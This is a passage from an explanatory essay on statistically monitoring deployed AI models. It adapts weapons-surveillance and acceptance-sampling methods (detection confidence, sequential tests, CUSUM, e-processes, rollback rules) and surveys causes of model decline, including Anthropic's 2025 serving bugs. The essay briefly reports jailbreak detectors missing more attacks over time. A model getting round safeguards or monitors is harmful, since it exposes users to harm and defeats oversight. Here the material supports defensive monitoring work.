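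An AI operator that wants a 90 percent chance of catching at least one of ten disastrous answers must likewise examine about a fifth of its traffic, whatever the total volume. If it samples only one request in 1,000, customers will have received about 2,300 bad answers by the time it has a 90 percent chance of having sampled one. That number is the same for any rare fault, because a rarer fault produces fewer bad answers per day but takes proportionally longer to find. With a million requests a day and a fault in one in 10,000, reaching that 90 percent chance takes 23 days. Random sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find faults that the operator can tolerate thousands of times. For a fault that must not happen even ten times, the operator needs to screen all or most of the traffic.

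### Tests that miss defects

So far we have assumed that testing a defective unit always reveals the defect. Bierbaum and Robertson call this the foremost assumption behind their calculation, and meeting it requires careful test design.

Real tests miss things. If a test recognises a defective unit with probability s, its test sensitivity, then a draw leads to a discovery only when the unit is defective and the test notices, which happens with probability p × s. The formula becomes:

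detection confidence = 1 − (1 − ps)^n

For rare defects, the number of tests needed is the number for a perfect grader divided by s, the fraction of defects the actual grader recognises. A grader that recognises 80 percent of bad answers raises the 23,025 tests for a fault in one in 10,000 to about 28,800, and one that recognises half of them doubles the number. In APHIS's example, detecting a disease in 10 percent of a large herd takes 33 animals with a test that catches 86 percent of cases, compared with 29 with a perfect test.

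APHIS counts everything that can go wrong between the animal and the result as part of sensitivity, including problems in collecting, handling and shipping the specimen. An AI operator should do the same, because even an excellent grader can miss a bad answer if the log is truncated or an attachment is missing.

Dividing by s works if the grader misses defects at random, because extra tests then make up for the misses. If the grader never recognises a certain kind of defect, such as a subtly wrong drug dose, then s is zero for that kind and no number of tests will reveal it. Environmental engineers face a similar problem after a clean-up. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) publishes formulas for the confidence that an area is clean when every sample comes back negative, and it treats the false negative rate as key to that calculation.

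### When most alarms are false

Graders also make the opposite mistake. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is bad and that a grader recognises every bad answer but wrongly flags 1 percent of the good ones. Among a million answers there are 100 bad ones, and the grader flags them all. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 good ones. Only 100 of the 10,099 flags are right, or about 1 percent. In general, with f as the share of good outputs that the grader wrongly flags:

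share of flags that are right = ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

When defects are this rare, a grader that is correct 99 percent of the time is wrong nearly every time it flags an answer. For half of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one good answer in 10,000. Weapons engineers meet this problem less often because they look for defects that affect a tenth of the stock. At that rate, 92 percent of the same grader's flags would be right.

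The detection formula does not work here. A sample of 23,025 answers would contain about two bad ones, and the grader would also wrongly flag about 230 good ones, so the operator is practically certain to see a flag whether or not the fault exists. Looking for a rise in the flag rate instead would take about 8.7 million answers. That many are needed for a 90 percent chance of detecting a rise from 1 percent to 1.01 percent, with a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the rate had risen. The operator would also have to know the grader's normal error rate almost exactly.

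Having a person check only the 230 or so flagged answers takes a hundredth of the work of reading the whole sample. APHIS's formula assumes no false positives, and the agency tries to make this nearly true during outbreaks with repeat tests, confirmation by a second laboratory and visits to the farm. It acknowledges that stricter confirmation lowers sensitivity, so an infected animal is more likely to be missed.

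The same trade-off occurs with two AI graders in sequence. Suppose each recognises 90 percent of bad answers and wrongly flags 1 percent of good ones, and that their mistakes are independent. Of the million answers, both would flag 81 bad ones and about 100 good ones, so nearly half of the remaining flags would be right. The combined sensitivity would fall to 81 percent, and the number of tests needed would rise from 23,025 to about 28,400. Two graders built on the same language model probably share many of their mistakes, so the second would remove fewer false alarms than this.

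### What zero failures prove

Most samples tested for rare defects contain none. A clean sample still puts an upper limit on the defect fraction, which Darby gives as 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n) for a large population, where n is the number of tests and C is the confidence level. After 13 clean tests, one can say with 90 percent confidence that the defect fraction is no more than 16 percent.

The same test result can support a stronger or weaker claim about the defect rate, depending on the confidence required. In an example from Bierbaum and Robertson, engineers test 25 units out of 500 and find no defects. They can be 93 percent confident that no more than 10 percent of the units are defective, but only 23 percent confident that no more than 1 percent are. A company that announces only "no failures in 25 tests" hasn't told readers what maximum defect rate it is claiming, or with what confidence.

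Raboin's reliability example shows how much the choice of confidence level matters. The US laboratories calculate weapon reliability at 50 percent confidence, where 693 clean tests are enough to credit a component with 99.9 percent reliability. A component with exactly that reliability would pass all 693 tests half the time. The laboratories used to work at 90 percent confidence, which requires about 2,300 clean tests for the same reliability. At 90 percent confidence, 693 clean tests support a reliability of only 99.67 percent, which allows more than three times as many failures as 99.9 percent.

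If a failure occurs on the 693rd test, the laboratories switch from a confidence limit to a simple average. One failure in 693 tests gives a failure rate of 0.14 percent, or a reliability of 99.86 percent. Raboin calculates that another 307 tests without a failure would restore 99.9 percent, since one failure in 1,000 is 0.1 percent. The simple average is more lenient than the confidence limit. At the original 50 percent confidence, a component with one failure would need about 1,680 tests in all to demonstrate 99.9 percent reliability.

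Confidence of 90 percent means that a product with the stated defect fraction would fail at least one test nine times out of ten. It does not mean a 90 percent chance that the product is sound, because that chance also depends on how common the defect was to begin with. Suppose that nine in ten new models had a fault in a tenth of their answers and the rest had no fault. After 22 clean tests, a model would still have a 47 percent chance of being faulty. If only one in ten new models had the fault, the chance would be about 1 percent.

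If testing destroys the weapons, engineers have to recalculate the limit on the defect rate for the stock that remains, a point Darby credits to a Sandia colleague, Douglas Loescher. If they draw 37 weapons from a stock of 100 and find them all good, they can be 90 percent confident that no more than five of the original 100 were bad. But any bad ones must be among the 63 that are left. If the tested weapons never return, the limit for the remaining stock is five in 63, or nearly 8 percent. AI tests don't use up the model, so an operator doesn't need this correction.

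A system can also have no recorded failures because nobody tested it. Energy department officials told GAO that missed tests do not change a weapon's assigned reliability, since only a test finding can do that. Missed tests do reduce confidence in the reliability figure, but the officials could not say by how much. Anyone reporting an AI failure rate should therefore always include the number and dates of the tests it is based on.

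In the mid-1960s the US programme stopped reporting confidence levels with its reliability figures. Raboin quotes an older report's explanation that confidence levels measure only sampling uncertainty, whereas the reliability figures also depended on engineers' judgement in combining different kinds of data. Including a confidence level might have implied that it covered the uncertainty in those judgements too. This concern is reasonable, but omitting the level also hides the sampling uncertainty, which engineers can calculate.

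There were too few underground tests to measure the reliability of the nuclear explosive package, so the laboratories report it to the Department of Defense as 1.0. Finding no defects in a sample could not establish that figure, because complete confidence that a stock has no defects requires testing every unit.

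## When should test results lead to a rollback?

A sample can't prove that a model has no faults, so an operator needs to decide in advance how many failures to tolerate and what to do if there are more. The most drastic response is a rollback, in which the operator withdraws a new version of a model or its scaffold and restores the previous one. Buyers of manufactured goods have faced a similar decision for about a century when choosing whether to accept a shipment or send it back.

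### Accepting or rejecting a lot

The formal method dates from the 1920s, when Harold Dodge of Bell Telephone Laboratories asked how many items in a shipment an inspector had to test. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) used probability theory to protect the buyer from bad shipments at the lowest inspection cost. The US military used the idea to test bullets in the Second World War, according to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* Dodge was a consultant to Sandia from 1958 to 1967, according to ASQ's *Harold F. Dodge*. Stockpile surveillance began during that period.

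The army's wartime tables grew into a military standard, MIL-STD-105. The Department of Defense published its last version, *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes*, in 1989 and cancelled the standard in 1995, but civilian standards based on it, such as ISO 2859-1, keep most of its structure.

An acceptance plan applies to a lot, which is a set of units made under essentially the same conditions at about the same time. The plan sets the sample size n and the acceptance number c, which is the largest number of failures the sample can contain if the lot is to be accepted. For an AI model, a lot could be one day's answers from one version. If the operator changes the scaffold at noon, the morning and afternoon answers belong in different lots.

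Any plan short of testing everything can go wrong in two ways. It can reject a good lot, which quality engineers call the producer's risk, or accept a bad one, the consumer's risk. For an AI operator, these are a needless rollback and a bad release that stays in service. A plan's operating characteristic curve gives the probability of acceptance at every defect fraction p. For a large population, one adds up the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to c failures:

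P(accept) = Σ (from i = 0 to c) of [n! / (i! (n − i)!)] × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)

If no failures are allowed, only the first term remains, (1 − p)^n, which is the detection formula's chance of missing a defect. The table compares the weapons programme's 22 tests, treated as an acceptance plan, with a larger plan from *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a chapter of an online textbook.

| Defect fraction | Accepted by 22 tests, no failures allowed | Accepted by 134 tests, up to 3 failures allowed |
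|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 95% |
| 2% | 64% | 72% |
| 5% | 32% | 9% |
| 10% | 10% | under 0.1% |

The plan with 22 tests rejects one in five products that have a defect rate of only 1 percent. This is tolerable for weapons, because a failed test leads to an investigation, not to scrapping the whole type. The plan would be a poor rollback rule, because a company that considers a 1 percent failure rate acceptable and releases a new version with that rate every week would roll back about ten good versions a year.

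Allowing a few failures makes it easier to tell good products from bad ones, but only with a larger sample. Double sampling can reduce the number of tests. In the textbook's example, a first sample of 88 replaces the 134 tests. The inspector accepts the lot after at most one failure and rejects it after four or more. After two or three failures, she tests another 88 units and accepts the lot if the two samples have no more than four failures in total. The risks are about the same as with 134 tests, but a lot with 1 percent defects takes only about 106 tests on average.

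### Tightening and relaxing

A single sampling plan does not account for the supplier's record. The military standard adds switching rules, which make inspection stricter after bad results and lighter after good ones. In the textbook's example, a simple scheme by the statistician Romboski, the inspector always tests 20 units from each lot. She normally accepts a lot with at most one failure, but after rejecting a lot she allows no failures until a lot passes.

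| Defect fraction | Accepted under normal plan | Accepted under strict plan | Accepted under switching scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 67% | 92% |
| 8% | 52% | 19% | 28% |

Switching between the plans keeps most of the normal plan's leniency towards good lots and most of the strict plan's severity towards bad ones, without extra tests. It works because a bad supplier is under the strict plan most of the time. The figures are long-run averages at a constant defect fraction, so the scheme doesn't give the same protection against the first bad lot after a good run.

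The rules in the military standard are slower to react. Inspectors switch to tightened inspection when they reject two lots within five consecutive ones, and return to normal after accepting five in a row. If they reject five lots in total during tightened inspection, they stop accepting lots until the supplier has corrected the cause. For lots of 1,201 to 3,200 units and a tolerated defect fraction of 1.5 percent, the normal plan allows five failures in 125 tests and the tightened plan allows three.

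Inspectors may use smaller samples after ten accepted lots with few defects in total, provided that production is steady. They must return to normal inspection when a lot fails or production becomes irregular. An AI operator could treat any change to the weights, the serving stack or the scaffold as irregular production and return to normal testing, however good the earlier results were.

These tables cover only tolerated defect fractions of 0.01 percent and above, a limit that matters for AI. The standard states that it is unsuitable for quality measured in defects per million.

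### Wald's test, one result at a time

An acceptance plan with a fixed sample size can waste tests. If the first three answers from a new model are all bad, there is little reason to grade another hundred. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes a test in which the evaluator reassesses the evidence after every result.

Suppose an operator considers a 1 percent failure rate acceptable and a 5 percent rate unacceptable, and wants at most about a 5 percent chance of either error. The test keeps a running likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far at a 5 percent failure rate divided by their probability at a 1 percent rate. The ratio starts at 1.

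Each failure multiplies the likelihood ratio by 5, because a failure has probability 0.05 at the bad rate and 0.01 at the good rate. Each pass multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The operator rejects the model when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α and accepts it when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α), where α is the chance of rejecting a good model and β is the chance of accepting a bad one. If both are 5 percent, the thresholds are 19 and 1/19. Testing continues while the ratio is between them.

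If the first two tests fail, the ratio reaches 25 and the operator rejects the model. A second failure by the eighth test also leads to rejection. Each pass multiplies the ratio by about 0.96, so the ratio falls below 1/19 only after 72 straight passes. One failure along the way multiplies the ratio by five, and the model then needs 39 more passes to offset it.

On average, the test takes about 113 results to decide on a model with a 1 percent failure rate and 79 on one with a 5 percent rate. A fixed-sample plan needs 181 results, with four failures allowed, to keep both risks within 5 percent. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average at those two failure rates. If the true rate lies between them, the test usually takes longer, and an unlucky run can take more than 181 results.

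The calculation treats every result as independent. Two wrong answers about the same unusual mortgage in one conversation would lead the bank to reject its assistant, even though they may have a single cause. BSI's *sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* recommends classifying an item only as good or bad, without counting its faults, if one fault is likely to cause others. The bank would then classify each conversation, rather than each answer, as good or bad.

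### Why daily testing needs other tools

Wald's test is designed for a single decision, but an operator who monitors a model repeats the test every day, so the errors accumulate. If each daily test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the operator can expect about 18 false alarms a year even if the model never changes.

Testing more often leads to more false alarms. *Who Drifted* (2026), which studies changes in AI systems and in the AI models that grade them, tested what it describes as the industry's standard practice, comparing recent results with a baseline after every observation. At a nominal 5 percent error rate, this method raised false alarms on 75 percent of the unchanged streams from one data set and 67 percent from another. In the first data set's streams that did change, 16 of 60 apparent detections came before the change.

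If Wald's test instead runs continuously with no lower threshold, a good record delays its response to a later rise in failures. After 1,000 results at a 1 percent failure rate, the likelihood ratio is typically around one in 50 billion. If the rate then jumps to 5 percent, the ratio takes roughly another 670 results to reach 19.

### CUSUM charts

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, solves this problem by not letting good results accumulate. It adds up scores:

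S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t)

Here S_t is the total after test t, and z_t is the score for that test. For pass/fail data, the natural score is the logarithm of Wald's multiplier. In the example above, a failure adds 39 times as much as a pass subtracts, so the operator can score a failure as 39 and a pass as −1. Because the total can't fall below zero, a year of good results leaves it no lower than a good week does.

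The alarm threshold determines the average run length, which the software company SAS defines as the expected number of samples before a signal. The run length should be long when nothing has changed and short after a change. With an alarm at 144 points, a model that stays at a 1 percent failure rate sets off a false alarm about once in 26,000 tests, or about once every 260 days at 100 tests a day.

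A simpler rule would be to raise the alarm on any day with five or more failures in 100 tests. It gives a false alarm about every 290 days, so the two are roughly comparable. They differ in how fast they notice a change:

| New failure rate | CUSUM, average delay | Daily rule, average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4 days | 1.8 days |
| 3% | 3.8 days | 5.5 days |

CUSUM's advantage over the daily rule is larger when the deterioration is modest, because CUSUM can combine three failures on Monday with four on Tuesday, while the daily rule counts each day separately. All these delays depend on a perfect grader, independent results, and an operator who knows the normal failure rate. The normal rate matters because a model that had always failed 2 percent of the time would set off this chart repeatedly without having changed.

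### Tests that allow any number of looks

A newer family of methods guarantees a limit on false alarms however often the operator looks. The central quantity is an e-process, which works like the bankroll of a gambler who bets against the claim that the model is acceptable. The gambler starts with one dollar, and after each test the bankroll changes by this rule:

E_t = E_(t−1) × [1 + λ(x_t − p₀)]

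Here x_t is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, p₀ is the highest acceptable failure rate, and λ is the size of the bet. The gambler must choose λ, between 0 and 1/p₀ inclusive, before seeing the result. If the chance of a failure is never above p₀, the multiplier averages at most 1, so the gambler can't expect to make money.

Ville's inequality guarantees that, for an acceptable model, the probability of the bankroll ever reaching 1/α is at most α. An operator who raises the alarm at 20 dollars therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how often they check. With p₀ = 0.01 and λ = 4.04, a failure multiplies the bankroll by 5 and a pass multiplies it by 0.96. Wald's likelihood ratio uses the same multipliers, so it is itself an e-process. The newer theory also lets the operator change the bet as results come in, and it covers cases where no exact probability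 model for the data is available.

An e-process that starts on release day still loses nearly all its money during a long good run. *E-detectors* (2022) deals with this by placing a new one-dollar bet at every test and combining the bets. In one version, the operator adds up the current value of all of them:

D_t = M_(1:t) + M_(2:t) + … + M_(t:t)

M_(s:t) is the value at test t of the bet that began at test s. Bets that began just before a change have lost little and grow quickly after it. According to *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026), if an alarm is raised when D_t ≥ A, the average number of tests before a false alarm is at least A, and the chance of a false alarm within the first m tests is at most m/A. With 100 tests a day and A = 36,500, the average time to a false alarm is at least a year, and the chance of one in the first 30 days is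 at most about 8 percent.

Some operators may want to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to α. The same paper does this by staking a fraction of a dollar on each new bet, so that the stakes never total more than one dollar, and raising the alarm when the bets' combined value reaches 1/α dollars. The later stakes must be tiny, so a change in the third year is harder to detect than one in the third week.

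In *Who Drifted*, an e-process kept false alarms within its limit without any calibration data. A well-calibrated classical detector related to CUSUM also kept to the limit but missed a subtle change in which a grader became more lenient. These results come from one set of experiments on two data sets. However, a CUSUM chart whose threshold suits the data can detect a change faster than an e-detector, whose guarantee against false alarms covers the worst case.

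### Proposals for clinical AI and language models

Medicine is an obvious place to use such tests, because a hospital may not notice for months that a diagnostic model has got worse. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9 percent of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. It argues that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with formal hypothesis tests.

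Their procedure first looks for a change in the data, such as older patients or a new scanner. If it finds one, a second test asks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance τ, so the claim under test is:

performance before − performance now ≤ τ

The tolerance, τ, is the most useful part of the proposal because the hospital must decide beforehand what size of drop matters. With enough patients, a test can detect a drop in accuracy of a tenth of a percentage point, which no doctor would care about. A separate test can check whether performance has fallen below an absolute minimum, so that a series of small declines, each tolerable compared with the last version, doesn't add up to an unacceptable model.

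Testing for changed data before testing performance is harder to justify for a language model. A misconfigured server can make answers worse even when the users and their questions stay the same, and a test for changed data would not detect the problem. The operator should therefore test performance directly even if the inputs look normal.

Performance tests need labels, meaning reliable judgments of whether each output was correct. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that labels are often late, expensive or missing. If a model misses a cancer on a scan, for example, the error may not be discovered for a year. Billing codes or laboratory results can stand in for the true outcome, but they add errors and can become less reliable over time. The proposed tests also assume that cases are independent within each period, and the paper does not cover language models.

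Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, makes the corresponding proposal for language models. Each completed interaction gets a score Z_t, for example for accuracy or for wrongly refusing a request, and the alarm time is:

τ = the first t at which W_t(Z_1, …, Z_t) > b

W_t can be a CUSUM total or another statistic, and the operator chooses the threshold b to limit false alarms. (Here τ is a time, not Dolin and colleagues' tolerance.) Xie's main point is that scores depend on what came before, because users react to earlier answers and tools feed their results back into the conversation. The test should therefore check whether the probability of a given score has changed, given the conversation so far. The paper proposes a framework but reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how well any particular score or threshold would work.

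Dependence also limits the newer methods. *E-detectors* does not require independent data, but the gambler's guarantee in the formula above holds only if the chance of failure stays at or below p₀ after every possible history. Suppose that 1 percent of messages fail overall, but a message that follows a failure in the same conversation fails 30 percent of the time. Even though the overall rate is acceptable, a gambler who raises the bet after each failure will make money and set off a false alarm. Sampling one message per conversation, or grading whole conversations, removes most of this problem.

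Operators can also use sequential tests to monitor a single task. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) summarises a method called E-valuator, in which a second model scores an agent's work after each step. The method divides the probability of those scores in unsuccessful runs by their probability in successful ones and raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 1/α. The operator has to estimate both probabilities from past runs with known outcomes, so the actual false alarm rate can exceed α if those runs are unrepresentative. An alarm is a reason to stop that run, but a rollback needs evidence about the whole model.

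### Matching the action to the signal

Even after a valid alarm, a release may be more likely good than bad. Suppose that one release in 50 raises the failure rate from 1 to 5 percent and the rest leave it unchanged. An alarm at a likelihood ratio of 20 raises the odds that a release is bad from 1:49 to 20:49, which is a probability of 29 percent.

Whether a test result justifies a rollback depends on how the harm from a needless rollback (C) compares with the harm from keeping a bad version until the operator knows more (H). Rolling back is the better choice when the probability that the release is bad exceeds C/(C + H). If H is nine times C, the threshold is 10 percent. If C is four times H, it is 80 percent. At a probability between these two thresholds, the operator should roll back at once in the first case and investigate first in the second. Keeping the old version ready to run lowers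 C, so the operator can roll back on weaker evidence.

Xie lists recalibration, a fallback system, an audit, human review and the suspension of a feature as possible responses to an alarm, without saying when to use which. One reasonable scheme would be:

| Signal | First action |
|---|---|
| The CUSUM total passes half the alarm threshold | Sample more, especially from recent traffic |
| The total reaches the threshold | Investigate, and check the grader as well as the model |
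| Failures are concentrated in one feature, language or customer group | Restrict or suspend that part |
| The new version fails clearly more often than the old one on the same requests | Roll back |
| A reviewer confirms one severe failure | Contain it at once, then investigate |

Extra sampling is a sensible response to a weak signal because it costs little and harms nobody if the signal was noise. The operator should draw fresh answers rather than regrade the same ones.

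The investigation matters because a rollback fixes only faults that the new version introduced. If customers have begun to ask harder questions, or a cloud company has installed faulty chips, the old version may fail just as often. To check this, the operator can run the same stored requests through both versions (a paired comparison) and may have an answer within hours.

A rollback or repair also changes the system, and Xie notes that old guarantees may need to be suspended and rebuilt after a change. *MIL-STD-1916*, the military standard that followed MIL-STD-105, is stricter and requires sampling to resume at the tightened stage if the government has stopped accepting a product.

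### When one failure is enough

It may be acceptable for an assistant to misstate a fee once in 1,000 answers, but not to give suicidal users instructions for an overdose at that rate. Waiting for a CUSUM total to build up in the second case would let more users be harmed before the rollback.

Military inspectors have long treated such cases separately. The 1989 standard defines a critical defect as one likely to make a product hazardous to people who use or depend on it, or to stop a major item such as a ship or missile from doing its job. Under *MIL-STD-1916*, if even one critical defect is found at any stage, the contractor must keep such units from delivery, notify the government, identify and correct the cause, and screen all available units, regardless of how many earlier units passed.

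The reason for this is statistical as well as moral. Suppose an operator can tolerate a certain failure once in a million answers and finds it once in a random sample of 1,000. If the true rate were one in a million, a sample of that size would have only a 0.1 percent chance of containing such a failure. Finding exactly one would be about 370 times as likely if the true rate were one in 1,000. A single case in a small random sample is therefore strong evidence that the failure is far too common.

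If the same case comes from a user's complaint, it is little evidence of how common the failure is. A service with ten million conversations a day may receive one true report of a disastrous answer even if such answers occur only once in ten million conversations. At that rate, the operator should still expect another victim about once a day, and the decision to roll back depends on how bad the harm is. In both situations, a person should confirm the case before a full rollback, because graders make mistakes and users sometimes invent conversations. The operator can block similar requests while that person checks.

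Sampling is a secondary safeguard against failures of this kind. For critical characteristics, *MIL-STD-1916* requires automated screening or a manufacturing process that fails safely, with sampling only to verify that the screening works. ASTM, an American standards body, warns that plans based on this standard are not intended for destructive tests or for products that can't feasibly be screened, so they are unsuitable for much of weapons testing. But an AI operator that finds one disastrous answer can search all its stored conversations for others like it.

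## How does a deployed model age?

A rollback fixes only the faults that a new version introduced, so an operator also needs to know how else a model can get worse after release. Weapons engineers classify defects by when and how they appear, distinguishing faults that were always present from those that develop with age. Most AI failures fit somewhere in this scheme.

### Four kinds of defect

In *Defect Types and Surveillance Strategies for One-Shot Items*, Bierbaum and Robertson describe four ways a device that can be used only once can be defective.

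A quality defect is present from the start and makes the unit fail completely, for instance by producing no output. The good units perform far above the required level, so measuring them more precisely doesn't help an engineer estimate how many units are defective.

A unit with insufficient margin works but falls a little short of the requirement. Suppose a battery must supply at least 24 volts, and a batch averages 25 volts with a standard deviation of half a volt. About 2 percent of the batteries will fall below 24 volts, which is two standard deviations below the average. Here, measuring the good batteries reveals the problem, because good and bad ones belong to the same spread of voltages.

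Margin loss produces the same shortfall over time. A product may leave the factory with plenty of its active ingredient and lose a little every year, until part of the stock drops below the minimum.

A latent defect appears suddenly in a unit that used to work. In stress voiding, for example, small gaps grow in a circuit's conducting path, but the circuit keeps working until they cut the path. Stress voiding may eventually affect every unit, whereas some kinds of corrosion occur only in units contaminated in the factory.

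Bierbaum and Robertson report that ageing in old devices shows up more often as latent defects than as a slow loss of margin. The difference depends partly on what engineers measure. If they only check whether current flows through a circuit, they see a sudden failure where measuring the circuit's gaps would have shown a shrinking margin. A complex weapon has too many parts and materials for anyone to measure every quantity that might matter.

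A wrong fact that an AI model learns in training is a quality defect. A filter that blocks any request with a risk score above 0.5 illustrates margin. If harmful requests score 0.55 on average, with some spread, the filter has little margin and lets a few through from the first day. If they score 0.9 at first but users gradually learn to phrase them more innocently, the filter loses its margin over months. AI systems also have latent defects, including a compiler fault at Anthropic and a hidden effect of fine-tuning, both described below.

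A model's weights don't wear out, so the model gets worse only because the world it is used in has changed, the serving stack or scaffold has changed, or someone has trained the weights further.

### When the questions or the correct answers change

The world can move away from a model in two ways, and the term distribution shift covers both. Let P(x) be the share of the traffic that consists of input x. The overall failure rate is then:

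failure rate = Σ (over all x) of P(x) × P(failure given x)

If users start asking different things, P(x) changes. If the correct answer to a question changes, P(failure given x) changes even though the model answers exactly as before.

Suppose the bank's assistant gets 0.1 percent of balance questions and 5 percent of mortgage questions wrong. When mortgage questions make up a tenth of the traffic, the overall failure rate is about 0.6 percent. If interest rates fall and mortgage questions grow to three tenths, the rate rises to about 1.6 percent. An operator that samples the two kinds of question separately can see that neither failure rate has risen, so the increase comes from the change in traffic.

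Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied real changes in what people ask, using WildChat, a collection of a million queries sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They divided the English prompts into 12 periods of about a month and fine-tuned pairs of small models. They fine-tuned one model in each pair on prompts up to an earlier month and the other on prompts up to the month of the test. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then judged which model answered that month's prompts better.

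The models with older training data lost 44 percent of these comparisons and won 37 percent. The losses tended to grow with the time gap. For example, models trained on the first few months and tested on month 7 could lose 53 percent and win only 30 percent. Seegmiller and Preum's headline average loss rate of 73 percent is much higher because it includes comparisons between user groups and between regions, where the mismatched models lost about 88 percent of the time. Those comparisons matter for ageing mainly when a product gains a new kind of customer, such as by launching in another country.

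The experiment shows how much newer training data would have helped, which isn't quite the same as how far a released model declines. The effect over time was also modest. Seegmiller and Preum read a small selection of prompts and found that later ones tended to be longer and have more instructions about format. Users may therefore become less satisfied with an unchanged model because they ask more of it.

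Changes in the correct answer can do more damage. A German tenant's objection to an eviction notice had to be a signed letter until January 1, 2025, when an email became enough. A model trained on the old rule will give a tenant who objected by email the outdated answer that the objection is invalid.

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tests two models on 115 questions based on German laws that changed after November 1, 2024. Both models' training data ended before that date. Without outside help, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome in 40 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 24 percent. Neither gave fully correct legal reasoning on any question. Many of the questions have only two possible outcomes, so random guessing would have done better than either model. The models presumably did worse because the old law often points to the opposite answer. Claude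 declined to answer 22 of the questions, but ChatGPT never did.

When the researchers supplied the law as it stood on the date in question, ChatGPT and Claude both reached the right outcome 83 to 87 percent of the time. When the models searched the web instead, ChatGPT was right 47 percent of the time and Claude 63 percent. The errors therefore came mostly from missing information, and an operator can correct much of the problem without changing the weights.

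Prior and colleagues selected only questions on which the law had changed, so these figures do not apply to other questions. If one in 100 questions to a legal assistant depended on such an amendment, and the model got 60 percent of those wrong, they would account for 0.6 percentage points of its overall failure rate. A random sample of all questions could easily miss a rise that small, but a few questions about each new amendment would reveal it.

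Graders should also separate outdated answers from invented ones. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes stale recall, where a model names a former holder of a position, from confabulation, where it names somebody who never held it. A grader that marks both as "wrong" mixes an ageing defect with one that may have existed on release day.

The closest parallel to a gradual loss of margin comes from medicine. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested models on clinical guidelines and grouped the results by the year of the current guideline. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the end of the training data. This is probably because few texts discuss a guideline in its first years, so the training data contains little about recent ones. If so, a model is already weak on the previous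 year's medicine at release. However, the trend shows how accuracy varies with the age of the guideline, not how one model's accuracy changes over time.

Users also learn new ways to misuse a model. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of attempts an unchanged detector missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent over nine months. People who want forbidden answers look for whatever the current safeguards miss, whereas corrosion in a weapon doesn't adapt to inspection. Good test results against last year's methods are therefore weak evidence that the safeguards will stop new ones.

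### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

A model can also get worse even when its weights and users stay the same. Anthropic has described two such episodes in unusual detail, one in its serving stack and one in a scaffold.

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) covers the misrouted requests mentioned earlier and two other faults that overlapped with them. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each needs its own software adjustments.

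On August 5, 2025, some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 began going to the wrong servers, which engineers had set up for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. At first, this affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in load balancing, which spreads work across servers, sent many more requests to those servers. The share peaked at 16 percent during one hour on August 31, a figure that InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also gives. The share was much lower on other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18 percent on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004 percent on Google's.

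Misrouting affected a larger share of users than of requests. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Even if only 0.8 percent of requests were misrouted, independently of one another, someone who sent 45 requests would have a 30 percent chance of at least one misrouting. The misroutings weren't independent, because the routing was "sticky", meaning that it tended to send a user's next message to the same wrong server, so some people got a run of poor answers while most got none. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4 and finished installing it everywhere by September 18.

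A second fault began on August 25, when Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use Google's TPU chips. A speed optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers, and code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change.

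The third fault is a good example of a latent defect. At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one of the most likely. In December 2024, engineers found that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most likely token when the software was set to choose without randomness. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could give different tokens the highest probability. The engineers added a workaround.

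In late August 2025 they fixed the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. A shortcut for finding the most likely tokens could return completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together. The same prompt might work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome.

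Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change on September 4. It also reversed the change in Opus 3 on September 12, after users reported similar symptoms, and in Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although engineers couldn't reproduce the problem there. They also replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which is slightly slower.

Users noticed the decline before Anthropic's tests detected it. Complaints began in early August but looked like normal variation in feedback, so Anthropic began investigating only when they became more frequent and persistent later that month. In *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, Anthropic thanks users for the detailed reports that helped it isolate the faults.

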